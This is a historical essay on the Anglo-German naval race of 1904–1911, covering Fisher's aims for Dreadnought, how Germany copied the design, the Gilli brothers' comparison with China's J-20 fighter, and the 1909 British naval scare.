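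Fisher rarely explained himself, but he got others to do it for him. He prompted Julian Corbett to answer Custance with a lecture on the value of speed and gun power, published in July 1907. In a January 1907 policy summary, according to Navy General Board, Fisher gave cost-effectiveness as Dreadnought's main advantage.

The best-known defence of Fisher is that another country would have built a similar ship if Britain had not. Arthur Marder, the American historian whose five volumes on Fisher's navy appeared between 1961 and 1970, made this the standard view. He held that other powers, Germany above all, were making similar plans, so Britain could choose only whether to be first.

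The historian John Brooks disagreed in 2007. He thinks the Admiralty should have kept to its decades-old policy of avoiding radical changes in design and relying on British yards to overtake any rival who made one. He argued that another class of improved pre-dreadnoughts would have kept Britain safe and postponed an expensive new round of building. By his account, Germany did not consider any design with more than four 11-inch guns until news of *Dreadnought* arrived. Ross replies that there was no point in building more slow ships with four heavy guns once the much faster *Invincibles* were on order.

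The American timetable supports Brooks's view that Britain could safely have waited. Britain could have seen the American plans, laid down a reply in 1906 or 1907, and still finished first. But it would have lost its head start over Germany. Sondhaus's completion dates show that Britain had at least seven dreadnoughts, counting battlecruisers, when Germany finished its first in October 1909.

A rough calculation shows how much the restart mattered. Let *w* be the worth of one old battleship, measured in new ones. German strength as a share of British strength is then:

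(new German + *w* × old German) ÷ (new British + *w* × old British)

The old ships here are the 24 German and 39 British battleships of 1904. The new ones are the dreadnoughts in service at the end of 1910, which by Sondhaus's dates were five German and ten British, including battlecruisers. The value of an old ship as a fraction of a new one is *w*. If *w* is 1, the two are equal and the count has not restarted. If *w* is 0, old ships are worthless, as the charge against Fisher assumes. A value of one-third has some basis, because American war games that began in 1903 rated a ship with twelve heavy guns as equal to three or more ordinary battleships.

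| | Germany | Britain | Germany as a share of Britain | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904, old ships only | 24 | 39 | 62% | 15 old ships |
| End of 1910, *w* = 1 | 29 | 49 | 59% | 20 |
| End of 1910, *w* = 1/3 | 13 | 23 | 57% | 10 new ships, or their equivalent |
| End of 1910, *w* = 0 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 5 new ships |

Germany's strength relative to Britain's fell in every case, and it fell furthest on the assumption that old ships were worthless. Germany had 62 per cent as many old ships as Britain and 50 per cent as many new ones, so any weighted combination of the two lies between those figures. Counting the old ships as worthless could raise Germany's relative strength only if Germany did better in the new type than in the old. Britain had ten dreadnoughts, so Germany would have needed seven to do that, but it had five.

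The result holds under some other ways of counting. Without the battlecruisers, there were four new German ships and seven British, a ratio of 57 per cent. If *Blücher*, a German hybrid that British planners counted as a battlecruiser, is included on the German side, the figure is 60 per cent. The calculation treats all new ships as equal. It also keeps the old fleets as they stood in 1904, including ships then under construction, although both navies later added ships and retired others.

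Britain's absolute lead, however, shrank. In 1904 Britain could have had 15 battleships overseas or under repair and still matched the whole German fleet. In 1910, counting only dreadnoughts, it could have spared only five. Germany could also overcome a smaller lead faster. It would have needed years to build 15 extra battleships, but at four ships a year, the rate it adopted in 1908, it could lay down five in little more than a year, so Britain had to keep building to preserve its lead.

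In 1906 Britain exchanged a large lead in a type of ship that was losing value for a small lead in the type that replaced it, and the small lead was easier to lose. Sondhaus counts nine German and ten British ships of the new type by the end of 1908, including unfinished ones. That comparison helped to cause the British naval scare of 1909.

### What it cost Germany

The new type interrupted German building. Germany's 1905–6 programme was for three battleships of the old type, and its designers then needed time to design a ship comparable to *Dreadnought*. Money for the first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, became available in April 1906, but construction began only in July 1907. Britain laid down its next battleship, funded in the same budget year as *Nassau*, in December 1906. Germany began *Nassau* about 20 months after Britain began *Dreadnought*.

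The new ships also cost more, and Tirpitz had to go back to the deputies for the money because his navy laws had fixed the number of ships for years ahead but not their price. German naval spending had been growing by roughly £1 million a year, but the budget for 1908–9 raised it from £13.9 million to £17 million. The increase covered both the higher price of each ship and a faster rate of building.

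Britain also had to pay for bigger ships, but it could raise the money more easily because it could tax incomes and wealth. Until 1913 the German imperial government relied mainly on consumption taxes, and it borrowed the money for half of its new dreadnoughts, according to 1914-1918-online.

The Kiel Canal let German warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without going around Denmark, but it was too small for dreadnoughts. Until Germany widened it, they had to take the longer route.

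Matthew Seligmann, a historian of the two navies, argues that Tirpitz had wanted to compete in numbers alone and that Britain forced Germany to compete in quality as well. Herwig goes further, saying that the new ships, together with Fisher's other reforms, "effectively blunted" the German challenge of 1900. That seems too strong, because Germany paid the higher price and from 1908 built faster than before. But each ship now took a larger share of what the Reichstag was willing to spend, and the army wanted money too.

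### Whom was the ship aimed at?

Historians have argued for more than thirty years about what Fisher and the Admiralty were trying to do in 1904 and 1905. Those aims determine whether the race can be described as a series of replies, in which Germany built a fleet, Britain answered with *Dreadnought*, and Germany copied it.

In the older account, *Dreadnought* was aimed at Germany. This account was often admiring. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Admiral Sir John Fisher* (1942) calls Fisher a "tornado of energy" and predicts that history will judge him the right man for the navy and the nation. Marder set the account out in full. In his version, the navy had lacked direction until Fisher took over, Germany was by then clearly the main threat, and *Dreadnought* was the chief means of meeting it, because British yards could build such ships faster and more cheaply than anyone else.

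Jon Sumida, writing in 1989, emphasised money instead. Britain faced a fiscal crisis and could no longer afford every kind of warship its empire seemed to need. Selborne, the First Lord, told the admirals to stop asking how to pay for an ideal plan and to start with a sovereign, a one-pound gold coin, and ask how much they could get out of it "that will really count for victory". In 1991 Charles Fairbanks added that fewer types of gun and ammunition would save money and improve shooting. He saw *Dreadnought* as a by-product of an attempted revolution in cruisers.

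Nicholas Lambert developed the strategic side in 1999. France had built large, fast armoured cruisers to attack British merchant shipping, while submarines and torpedo boats were making narrow waters too dangerous for battleships. Lambert argues that Fisher responded by planning to defend Britain's coasts with submarines and torpedo craft and to send squadrons of battlecruisers wherever trade or the empire needed them. On this view, Fisher was preparing mainly for war with France and Russia, and the most important ship of 1905 was the battlecruiser *Invincible*.

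Fisher's own words support much of this. In a paper of May 1904 he asked "what is the use of Battleships as we have hitherto known them?" and answered "NONE!" Selborne wrote in the margin that the Japanese, then winning a naval war, did not seem to agree. But Fisher's paper also included a 21-knot battleship among the four types of vessel the navy should build. Ross thinks Fisher accepted *Dreadnought* as a step towards the battlecruiser. It would prove the turbine and the single calibre in a ship that conservative officers respected, and he could hurry the work along at Portsmouth, a yard he knew well. He had less control at Armstrong Whitworth, the private firm that had designed *Invincible*.

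If that was Fisher's plan, it went wrong. *Dreadnought* was at sea more than a year before the first battlecruiser, and he had praised it so loudly that he could hardly refuse to order more ships like it.

Seligmann rejects the revised account. He finds it hard to see what threat France and Russia posed after the Japanese destroyed the Russian fleet. He notes that British naval intelligence, by contrast, had been studying the German danger since the start of the century and respected German engineering and crews. He also points out that Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914, and that all of them faced Germany across the North Sea.

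The revisionists had said little about how the Admiralty rated the French and Russian fleets. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* examines the intelligence reports and finds that the Admiralty rated both poorly. In 1900 Custance, then in charge of intelligence, called the Russian navy "an artificial production" that could not stand a long struggle. A year later he argued that Britain should welcome a Russian sortie from the Black Sea as a chance to destroy the ships. Attachés in Paris reported that the French navy's plans changed with every minister. The French naval staff opposed joint operations with the Russians because it expected them to get in the way.

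This evidence is strong on battle fleets but weaker on trade. Camille Pelletan, who became French navy minister in 1902, disrupted the battleship programme because he preferred cruisers and submarines. That made France less dangerous in a fleet action, but cruisers and submarines were the vessels that Lambert says worried Fisher. But British intelligence warned in 1902 that Germany could also attack Atlantic shipping, by arming its fast passenger liners. These could make 23 knots, which was too fast for any existing British battleship but not for a battlecruiser, and 1914-1918-online lists hunting them among the type's purposes. Even a ship built to protect trade may therefore have been intended partly for use against Germany.

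Separating the design of *Dreadnought* from the decision to build more ships like it makes the dispute easier to settle. The committee worked on the design between January and March 1905, when Russia still had a large fleet. Britain had come close to war with Russia a few months earlier, and its agreement with France was less than a year old. The 32 battleships that Seligmann counts provide little evidence of what Fisher wanted that winter, because Britain ordered nearly all of them later, for reasons that arose later. The Admiralty most likely wanted ships that could deal with any enemy and would give good value for money, and Germany was one enemy among several.

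In January 1906 another of Fisher's committees considered what to build next. Fisher had hoped it would recommend merging the battleship and the armoured cruiser into one fast type. But by then Russia had lost its fleet, and the only serious near-term threat was Germany, which was building battleships. The committee advised that all the large armoured ships in the coming budget be of the *Dreadnought* type.

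## 1906–1914: How Germany copied the new battleship

German designers were working on a battleship with heavy guns of a single calibre before Britain laid down *Dreadnought*. They had started in 1903 with conventional designs, with four 11-inch guns and a larger number of 8.3-inch ones, and Emperor Wilhelm approved one of these in January 1905. Almost at once Berlin learned that Britain's *Lord Nelson* class would carry ten 9.2-inch guns besides its heaviest ones, and that the class after it would probably be stronger still. The designers began again, and on 18 March 1905 Wilhelm approved a ship with eight 11-inch guns. A version with twelve was approved on 4 October, two days after work began on *Dreadnought* at Portsmouth. John Brooks's claim that Germany considered no more than four such guns until it had news of *Dreadnought* is therefore right only if the estimates of early 1905 count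 as news.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares Germany's effort to copy the new British battleship with China's attempt to copy American stealth fighters. In their account, Tirpitz's office systematically ignored intelligence about the British ship and halted research on turbines, fire control and long-range guns. They add that German yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905, though the yards had known of the new idea since 1903. The March 1905 design suggests that this last claim goes too far, but the motive they give for the neglect is convincing. Better ships cost more, and Tirpitz feared that a higher price would break up the coalition that supported his fleet.

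### Hull, guns and armour

Germany laid down its first four dreadnoughts, the *Nassau* class, between June and August 1907, and had all four in service by the end of May 1910. The table covers the name ship of each class.

| | Laid down | In service | Heavy guns | Engines | Designed speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* | October 1905 | December 1906 | ten 12-inch | turbines | 21 knots |
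| *Nassau* | July 1907 | October 1909 | twelve 11-inch | pistons | 19 knots |
| *Helgoland* | 1908 | 1911 | twelve 12-inch | pistons | 20.5 knots |
| *Kaiser* | December 1909 | August 1912 | ten 12-inch | turbines | 21 knots |

*Nassau* could fire eight guns to either side, as *Dreadnought* could, but it needed twelve guns to do so. Its piston engines left too little room in the hull for the magazines that more centreline turrets would have required, so the designers put one turret at each end and two on each side. A German 11-inch shell weighed 666 pounds and a British 12-inch shell 850, so *Nassau*'s eight-gun broadside weighed 5,328 pounds, or 78 per cent of *Dreadnought*'s 6,800. The weight of the side turrets also made *Nassau* and its sister ships roll badly in the ordinary North Sea swell until the navy fitted extra keels. *Nassau* was a real dreadnought, but it was slower than the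 British ship, which it followed by almost three years.

The *Helgoland* class caught up with British battleships in gun calibre. Gilli and Gilli report that German industry had little trouble moving to larger guns, and that by some accounts Germany had the most advanced naval guns in the world by 1914. Its chemical industry supplied better propellant, and its shells pierced armour better than British ones. But when the *Kaiser* class entered service with 12-inch guns, Britain had already moved to 13.5-inch ones.

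German turrets were also designed for moderate range, because planners did not expect to fight at longer distances. Germany knew how to build guns that reached further, but those of the *Kaiser* class could be raised only far enough to reach about 20,500 yards. At the Dogger Bank in January 1915, British ships opened fire from beyond the reach of the German guns, and the German navy afterwards altered the mountings to add nearly 2,000 yards.

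Germany had led in armour since the 1890s. Six inches of plate from Krupp, the steel and arms firm, stopped about as much as eight inches made by the older Harvey process. Gilli and Gilli count this among the fields where Germany overtook Britain, but it is weak evidence about the years after 1906, because British makers had by then long been producing plate by Krupp's process under licence. German designers went on to make their ships very hard to sink. The main armour belt grew from nearly 12 inches in *Nassau* to nearly 14 in *Kaiser*, and an inner steel wall ran behind it, with coal stored in front of the wall, to contain the blast of a torpedo. Mines and torpedoes had sunk or crippled several battleships in the Russo-Japanese War, and an uncharted rock had nearly wrecked a German battleship in 1901.

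### Turbines and fire control

Germany took longer to adopt the turbine than any other part of *Dreadnought*. In 1905 the navy's construction department advised against turbines in heavy warships, mainly because of the price. Parsons's company had a monopoly and asked for a royalty of one million marks on every engine. Tirpitz later arranged for a British company to set up a turbine plant in Germany, though according to Gilli and Gilli he did nothing to help German firms learn from it.

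By 1910–11 even German companies without a foreign partner had learned to make modern turbines, some of them better than British ones. The battlecruiser *Von der Tann* entered service with turbines in September 1910, and the five ships of the *Kaiser* class followed. Two of the five had Parsons turbines throughout, one had turbines from the electrical firm AEG, and one had them from the shipbuilder Schichau. *Kaiser* reached almost 23.5 knots on trial.

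By then the German navy was limited more by money than by knowledge. During a budget crisis in 1908, Tirpitz had to agree that the new class would cost no more per ship than *Helgoland*. Turbines were much more expensive than pistons, so he gave up one of the six turrets to pay for them. The navy also tried to get ahead of Britain by planning a diesel engine for the middle shaft of the fifth ship, *Prinzregent Luitpold*. No one had tested a diesel of that size, and it was not ready until 1918, so the ship went to war with two shafts instead of three. Developing the diesel took about a decade, compared with the few years Germany needed to adopt the turbine, which Britain had already proved.

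Germany began well behind in fire control. Its device for following an enemy's changing bearing dated from 1897 and was clumsier than the British equivalent, the Dumaresq. Until 1910 the navy designed its equipment for fights at around 6,000 yards, less than half the distance at which Russian and Japanese ships had hit each other in 1904. After *Dreadnought* appeared, German officers recognised the weakness and began work on a better instrument. For comparison, they bought a set of the latest equipment from a British company that led the field in 1907, and the two performed about equally well in tests.

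The British navy went on improving its instruments, and Germany kept pace. Gilli and Gilli cite assessments that by early 1915 German rangefinders were as accurate at 20,000 yards as standard British ones at 15,000 to 16,000. German gunners could also straddle a target, landing some shells beyond it and some short, after fewer corrections.

Very little of this depended on spying. The idea for the ship had been published, the best foreign instruments were for sale, a foreign company was willing to build a factory in Germany, and firms such as Krupp and AEG could do much of the rest. Naval intelligence mattered most in early 1905, when the designers learned from it that their latest plan was already too weak. Gilli and Gilli trace none of the later gains to stolen plans.

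### Three to five years

They estimate that Germany took three to five years to copy *Dreadnought*, which fits the dates reasonably well. *Nassau* entered service two years and ten months after the British ship, and *Von der Tann*, with turbines, after three years and nine months. *Kaiser* was the first German battleship to match *Dreadnought* in gun calibre, turbines and speed together, but it took five years and eight months, and by then Britain had better ships too.

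The estimate is less impressive if Germany was already close to the British level. Gilli and Gilli write that German battleships before 1906 were significantly inferior and that the industry had only a little over a decade of serious experience. But the design gap was already small around 1900, and the last German pre-dreadnoughts, the *Deutschland* class, were ordinary battleships for their time except for their 11-inch heavy guns. Germany had stayed close to Britain and had to do so again when British design changed, which is easier than starting from far behind.

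The best test of the result came on 31 May 1916 at Jutland, off the Danish coast, in the only battle between the two main fleets. Gilli and Gilli cite 117 British hits, or 2.45 per cent of the shells fired, and 83 German hits, or 2.3 per cent. They conclude that the two fleets were generally on a par in technology. German fire was excellent at first and grew worse, while British fire improved. They attribute this to better British drill, tactics and experience.

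The rates imply that Britain fired about 4,800 heavy shells and Germany about 3,600. If every shell had the same independent chance of hitting, two equally good fleets would differ by 0.15 percentage points or more about two times in three, so the difference is not evidence that either fleet shot better. The figures also cannot establish that the fleets were equal, because one side would have had to hit over a quarter more often than the other before chance became an unlikely explanation. Real shells were fired in salvoes from a common aim, so they give even less information than this calculation assumes. Counts that include German hits on old British armoured cruisers, many at very short range, raise the German rate above 3 per cent. The light favoured the German gunners in the afternoon and the British in the evening, which may explain as much of the pattern as drill does.

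Hit rates also don't measure what happened to a ship after a hit. The British battlecruisers *Indefatigable* and *Queen Mary* blew up within half an hour of each other. German ships kept most of the propellant for each shot in a brass case, and the *Kaiser* class had flash-tight doors on the hoists that brought ammunition up to the guns. British crews probably increased the danger by handling their charges carelessly. Even so, within ten years of building a first dreadnought that was inferior to the British original, Germany had ships that were in some ways better protected than their opponents.

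### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli wrote about these ships to explain why the same feat would be difficult now. They argue that a rising state enjoys what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness only under two conditions. Many scholars of international relations assume that rising states have this advantage, which means that they save the cost of research, avoid the pioneer's mistakes and can spend the savings on improvements. According to Gilli and Gilli, the imitator must already have, or be able to acquire quickly, the factories, laboratories and skilled people needed to use foreign know-how, and the know-how must be of a kind that can be transferred.

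Before 1914 an industrial country could meet both conditions. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars used much the same machine tools, and a firm could easily move from one product to another. Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable engine within a year of starting to make aircraft engines. Krupp could apply its knowledge of steel to warships. An engineer who saw a new machine, or read a good description of it, could usually work out why it performed as it did.

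Weapons have since become far more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components may be incompatible, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of parts, from about 45,000 pairs for 300 parts to 45 billion for 300,000. The components in most pairs never affect each other, but designers have to discover which ones do. In an interview with The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a perfect component that corrodes because of the metal next to it. In one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it visible to radar.

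Engineers learn to avoid such faults by building, testing and repairing. They never write down much of what they learn, and often could not. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, and it can disappear even from the organisation that created it. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that it had made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Few records survived, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

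The knowledge is also divided among more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft to enter service, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. A defector from the F-35 project could take away only a small part of what its engineers knew.

Stolen plans are also of limited use without the right machines. A spy ring in the US Navy told the Soviet Union how America made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to cut them. (Moscow later bought suitable machines from companies in Japan and Norway, in breach of Western export controls. Missing equipment can sometimes be bought, which is harder to do with decades of experience.)

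### The Chinese stealth fighter

If the usual view were right, China should have found copying easier than Germany did, and Gilli and Gilli chose the two cases for that reason. The German economy grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916, and the Chinese economy by 3,092 per cent between 1991 and 2017. German military spending doubled, while China's rose roughly tenfold. Germany also had to pay for a huge army, whereas China faced no serious threat on land after the Soviet Union collapsed.

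China also had much more foreign knowledge to work from. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, and it received help with aircraft or components from Russia, Israel and European firms.

China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, still took about twenty years. Work began in the late 1990s, test flights followed around 2010, and the aircraft entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22 that it resembled. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior in several ways. Its small forward wings and the shape of its sides and rear made it easier to detect. China had spent some $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the one intended for the J-20 had exploded in a ground test, so the aircraft flew with weaker ones.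 The flight-control software also had faults.

They also argue that copying saved China little money. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. That is still a modest though not negligible reward for so much espionage.

They apply a stricter test to China than to Germany. They count Germany as successful because it soon posed a serious challenge, and much of their evidence comes from ships and instruments of 1915 and 1916. They count China as unsuccessful because the J-20 fell short of the F-22 in several respects, but *Nassau*, with its old-fashioned engines and lighter shells, fell short of *Dreadnought* in much the same way. If the test is when the first ship or aircraft of the new type entered service, Germany was about three years behind its rival and China twelve.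 That difference supports their general argument, but it is smaller than a contrast between success and failure suggests.

Although China had access to more foreign technology in total, Britain was more willing than the United States to let its firms sell military technology to its challenger. A British firm sold the German navy its best fire-control equipment in the middle of the race, while no American firm could legally have sold China F-22 sensors. Some of Germany's speed may have come from Britain's relaxed attitude to exports rather than the simplicity of the technology.

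### The critics, and the fighters in 2026

In *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the journal that had published it, and Gilli and Gilli replied. Horowitz, a political scientist, had long thought that copying the hardware of a military innovation was easier than reorganising the armed forces to use it. He had also warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". In a 2018 article on artificial intelligence, he was less certain, writing that private companies might spread military uses quickly, or that those uses might prove hard to derive from commercial products. Gilli and Gilli answer the commercial argument by saying that civilian and military production have grown apart. Civilian firms have no reason to learn how to hide an aircraft from radar, so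 a strong civilian industry helps an imitator much less than Krupp's steelworks helped Tirpitz.

The Gilli brothers told Gady that political scientists most often objected that a state that wants a technology badly enough will get it. Mauro Gilli pointed to China, which had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s. He thought a determined state could fund the work needed to gain experience, but could not much shorten the time it took.

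Robert Farley, another political scientist, took the argument seriously in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), noting that it contradicts a common assumption that weapons technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers. But he objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little when a small flaw lets an enemy see an aircraft first. They added that a Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, yet the practice had hardly spread. This answers Farley's objection for a duel between two aircraft, but it is less persuasive for a whole war, in which numbers, missiles and distance from base also count.

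Since 2019 China has overcome some of the problems that Gilli and Gilli described. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'* reports that the J-20, after early engine trouble, has flown with the WS-15, the more powerful Chinese engine intended for it. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) calls the J-20's stealth unproven but accepts that perhaps 300 were in service by June 2025. China has since added a second type, the J-35A, and the United States is the only other country that operates two fighters of this generation. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese aircraft flew in daylight, with shapes that copy neither the F-22 nor the F-35. Roggeveen (2026), in *China's Military Is Now Leading*, writes that China has moved from imitating Western technology to leading in several fields.

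19FortyFive, a defence news site, argues that American aircraft probably keep an advantage in combining data from many sensors, and that American crews have more experience of joint operations. The site's *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat The F-22* (2026) argues that China is building so many fighters that it does not need to match American aircraft one for one. Espionage also helped China. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official quoted in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), said that it had made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

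Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that stolen designs would not quickly give China an equal fighter. Their forecast that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon" has held up less well, because China kept building and testing until it had gained much of the experience it lacked. It is uncertain how close the Chinese and American fighters now are, because they have never met in battle and both militaries keep the most important measurements secret.

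## 1908–1911: The British naval scare and the decision to outbuild Germany

Germany learned to build dreadnoughts within a few years, but whether it could close the gap in fleet size depended on how many each government would pay for. In 1908 Germany began ordering capital ships at twice the British rate.

### Four ships a year

The German Navy Law of 1906 raised the planned number of large cruisers from 14 to 20. Germany was then building three large ships a year. The 1908 law shortened the life of a battleship to 20 years, which raised the rate to four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911. The rate was then to fall to two a year from 1912 to 1917. Sondhaus explains that the law also turned the 20 large cruisers into battlecruisers, so the planned number of capital ships rose from 38 to 58. The British government understood that all 58 were to be less than 20 years old by 1920, according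 to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1910).

Tirpitz never meant to let the building rate fall to two ships a year. He planned another law to fill the gap and bring the fleet to at least 60 ships. A fleet of 60 ships that each last 20 years needs three replacements a year, indefinitely, and the navy laws would have required the Reichstag to pay for them.

Britain was meanwhile building less. Balfour's government, which left office in December 1905, had recommended four large ships a year. Many of the Liberals who replaced it had campaigned for lower spending on arms and more on social reform, and they laid down three ships in 1906–7, three in 1907–8 and two in 1908–9. Reginald McKenna, who became First Lord of the Admiralty in 1908, later told the Commons that the government had hoped other countries would follow its example. In that speech, which is in Hansard's *shipbuilding naval policy*,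 he counted eight British ships begun in the three years and eleven German ones. (His eleven must include the hybrid *Blücher*.)

By the end of 1908, Britain's lead over Germany in dreadnoughts had shrunk to ten against nine, counting unfinished ships. Only four of these ships were in service, all of them British.

### What the Admiralty knew

British governments had felt able to let a rival start building first because British yards could overtake it. From 1905, reports from the British naval attachés in Berlin made this look less certain. Seligmann traces these reports through the archives in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. In October 1906 the attaché Philip Dumas estimated that six German yards could each complete an 18,000-ton battleship within two years.

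The Admiralty took this calmly at first, because the pace of dreadnought building depended on the heavy guns and turrets, which took longer to make than the hulls and in Germany came mainly from Krupp. But Krupp's works at Essen were growing by about five acres a year, and in 1907 Dumas found two huge workshops being built there for German government orders alone. In July 1908 Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that once the new plant was working, Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. An Admiralty report that May had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each delivered in two years.

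The first apparent evidence that Germany planned to use its shipbuilding capacity came in October 1908, when the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909–10 programme to builders. The contracts were not due until April 1909, and the Reichstag had not voted the money. Herbert Heath, the new attaché, confirmed the story and soon added that the builders were collecting materials.

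The Admiralty wanted a second source and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a director of the arms firm Vickers. In February 1909 Dawson visited the Blohm & Voss yard in Hamburg, where he noticed material for a ship that the yard had not yet begun. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to admit him, so he walked out on the sea ice in front of it and saw a battleship's keel on a slip from which the yard had just launched a small cruiser, apparently ahead of time. He also passed on word that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909. Nickel went into armour and heavy guns, and the main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

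Popular accounts give H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, a large part in the scare because he boasted in the newspapers that he had warned the Admiralty about Krupp. He did warn it, in 1906 and again in 1908, but his company made guns, and the navy's Controller asked for confirmation "from an unprejudiced source". Dumas had provided it before Mulliner's second warning. The Admiralty was less careful about Dawson, whose firm also stood to gain from a bigger programme, although Heath's reports and Tirpitz's later admissions confirm the main part of what he said.

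### Thirteen, seventeen or twenty-one

The Admiralty forecast how many dreadnoughts Germany would have by the spring of 1912. Germany's programmes up to 1908–9 provided nine, and each later programme added four. On the usual timetable, the 1909–10 ships would also be ready, making 13. If Germany was ordering and finishing ships early, the next year's four might be ready too, making 17, and if it continued to do so, another four might bring the total to 21.

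| German dreadnoughts | Number |
|---|---|
| Forecast for spring 1912, usual timetable | 13 |
| Forecast for spring 1912, ships ordered and finished early | 17 |
| Forecast for spring 1912, full use of German capacity | 21 |
| Balfour's highest figure, for July 1912 | 25 |
| Actual number in spring 1912 | 10 |

Balfour, now leader of the opposition, gave his figure in the Commons on 16 March 1909, according to The Spectator (1909). Seligmann counts ten German ships in spring 1912, and by Sondhaus's dates the tenth joined the fleet only in May.

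The forecast for 1911 was also wrong. According to a cabled report in Papers Past, McKenna told the Commons that Germany would complete 13 dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine. It had nine at the end of that year. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee on 17 March 1909 that Germany would not have 13 ships until late 1912, and the thirteenth entered service that October. Germany did not have 17 until August 1913, or 21 until after the war had begun.

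### Where the forecast went wrong

At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that the navy had promised two ships to their builders early, in the autumn of 1908. The battleship *Oldenburg* was promised to Schichau and the battlecruiser *Goeben* to Blohm & Voss. He said the navy got a better price that way. The builders could start early at their own expense if they wanted to keep their workmen, but the navy expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909.

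The mistake was to assume that a ship begun early would be finished early. *Oldenburg* is the best test because, according to Sondhaus, it was the only ship laid down ahead of time, by one month. It took 38 months to complete. Britain began *Hercules* four months after *Oldenburg* and finished it ten months before. Both of the disputed German ships missed even the official completion date of 8 April 1912 recorded in Hansard (1910).

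Seligmann traces the error to what British observers could see. They reported accurately on the well-equipped yards and gun factories they toured, but knew little about how the German navy dealt with its suppliers. The navy changed designs during construction and inspected important parts late. Almost all its armour came from Krupp and one partner firm, Dillinger, which had no competitor to fear and rarely delivered on time. German yards therefore needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, much to Tirpitz's displeasure. British intelligence had watched gun production because that was the usual bottleneck. When Krupp enlarged its gun shops, the Admiralty concluded that Germany could build faster, although armour plate had become the bottleneck.

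The forecast also went beyond the evidence for early ordering. McKenna spoke of four ships brought forward, but when Balfour pressed him, he said he believed builders had collected materials for only two, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *The British Navy* (1909). The Admiralty had also heard an innocent explanation. Dumas said that when he returned from Berlin in August 1908, he told Fisher that German yards were short of work and that the German navy was starting ships early to keep men employed. Part of his account dates from later, but ten days after their meeting Fisher wrote to McKenna about an extra German dreadnought and gave slack work in the dockyards as the reason.

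Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, called the reports "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of using the alarm to get money. Seligmann makes a good case that the Admiralty believed the reports. Sir Alfred Winsloe, one of the Sea Lords (the admirals on the Admiralty's board), gave the forecasts of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer whom he had no reason to mislead. An internal Admiralty publication still treated the early contracts as fact in January 1913. McKenna, who had made his name by cutting expenditure, damaged his reputation by asking for more. Fisher is harder to read, since he said whatever suited the moment, but he fought much harder for these ships than for earlier programmes.

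Seligmann also defends the pessimism as prudence. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of the published schedule, and once he had ordered some early, London stopped trusting his assurances about delivery. Fisher wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying!" Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, argued that Britain should go by what Germany could do and ignore its stated intentions. This rule was sensible, but it depended on a good estimate of what Germany could do, which was the weakest part of British intelligence.

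### How four ships became eight

The number of ships the Admiralty asked for depended on the forecast of German strength. In February 1909 Britain had 12 dreadnoughts built or under construction. Four more would make 16, enough if Germany had 13 but one too few if it had 17. Against 17 German ships, six more would give Britain a lead of one, and eight a lead of three.

McKenna asked the Cabinet for six ships in December 1908. Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then at the Board of Trade and opposed to naval increases, would accept only four. Lloyd George warned that a naval budget of £38 million would drive the radical Liberals to "open sedition". In January the Sea Lords signed a statement affirming that Germany was accelerating its naval construction, and made it known that they would resign together if the Cabinet ignored them. The Admiralty then raised its demand to eight.

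On 24 February the Cabinet agreed to lay down four ships in 1909–10 and four more by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. The Conservative press and opposition wanted all eight immediately, and George Wyndham, a Conservative member of Parliament, supplied the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait." Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, defended the compromise using a figure of 17 German ships, while Balfour attacked it using a figure of at least 21. The Commons voted 322 to 83 against an attempt to block the increase. Churchill later joked that "The economists wanted four, the Admiralty wanted six, and we compromised on eight," a line repeated in *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023).

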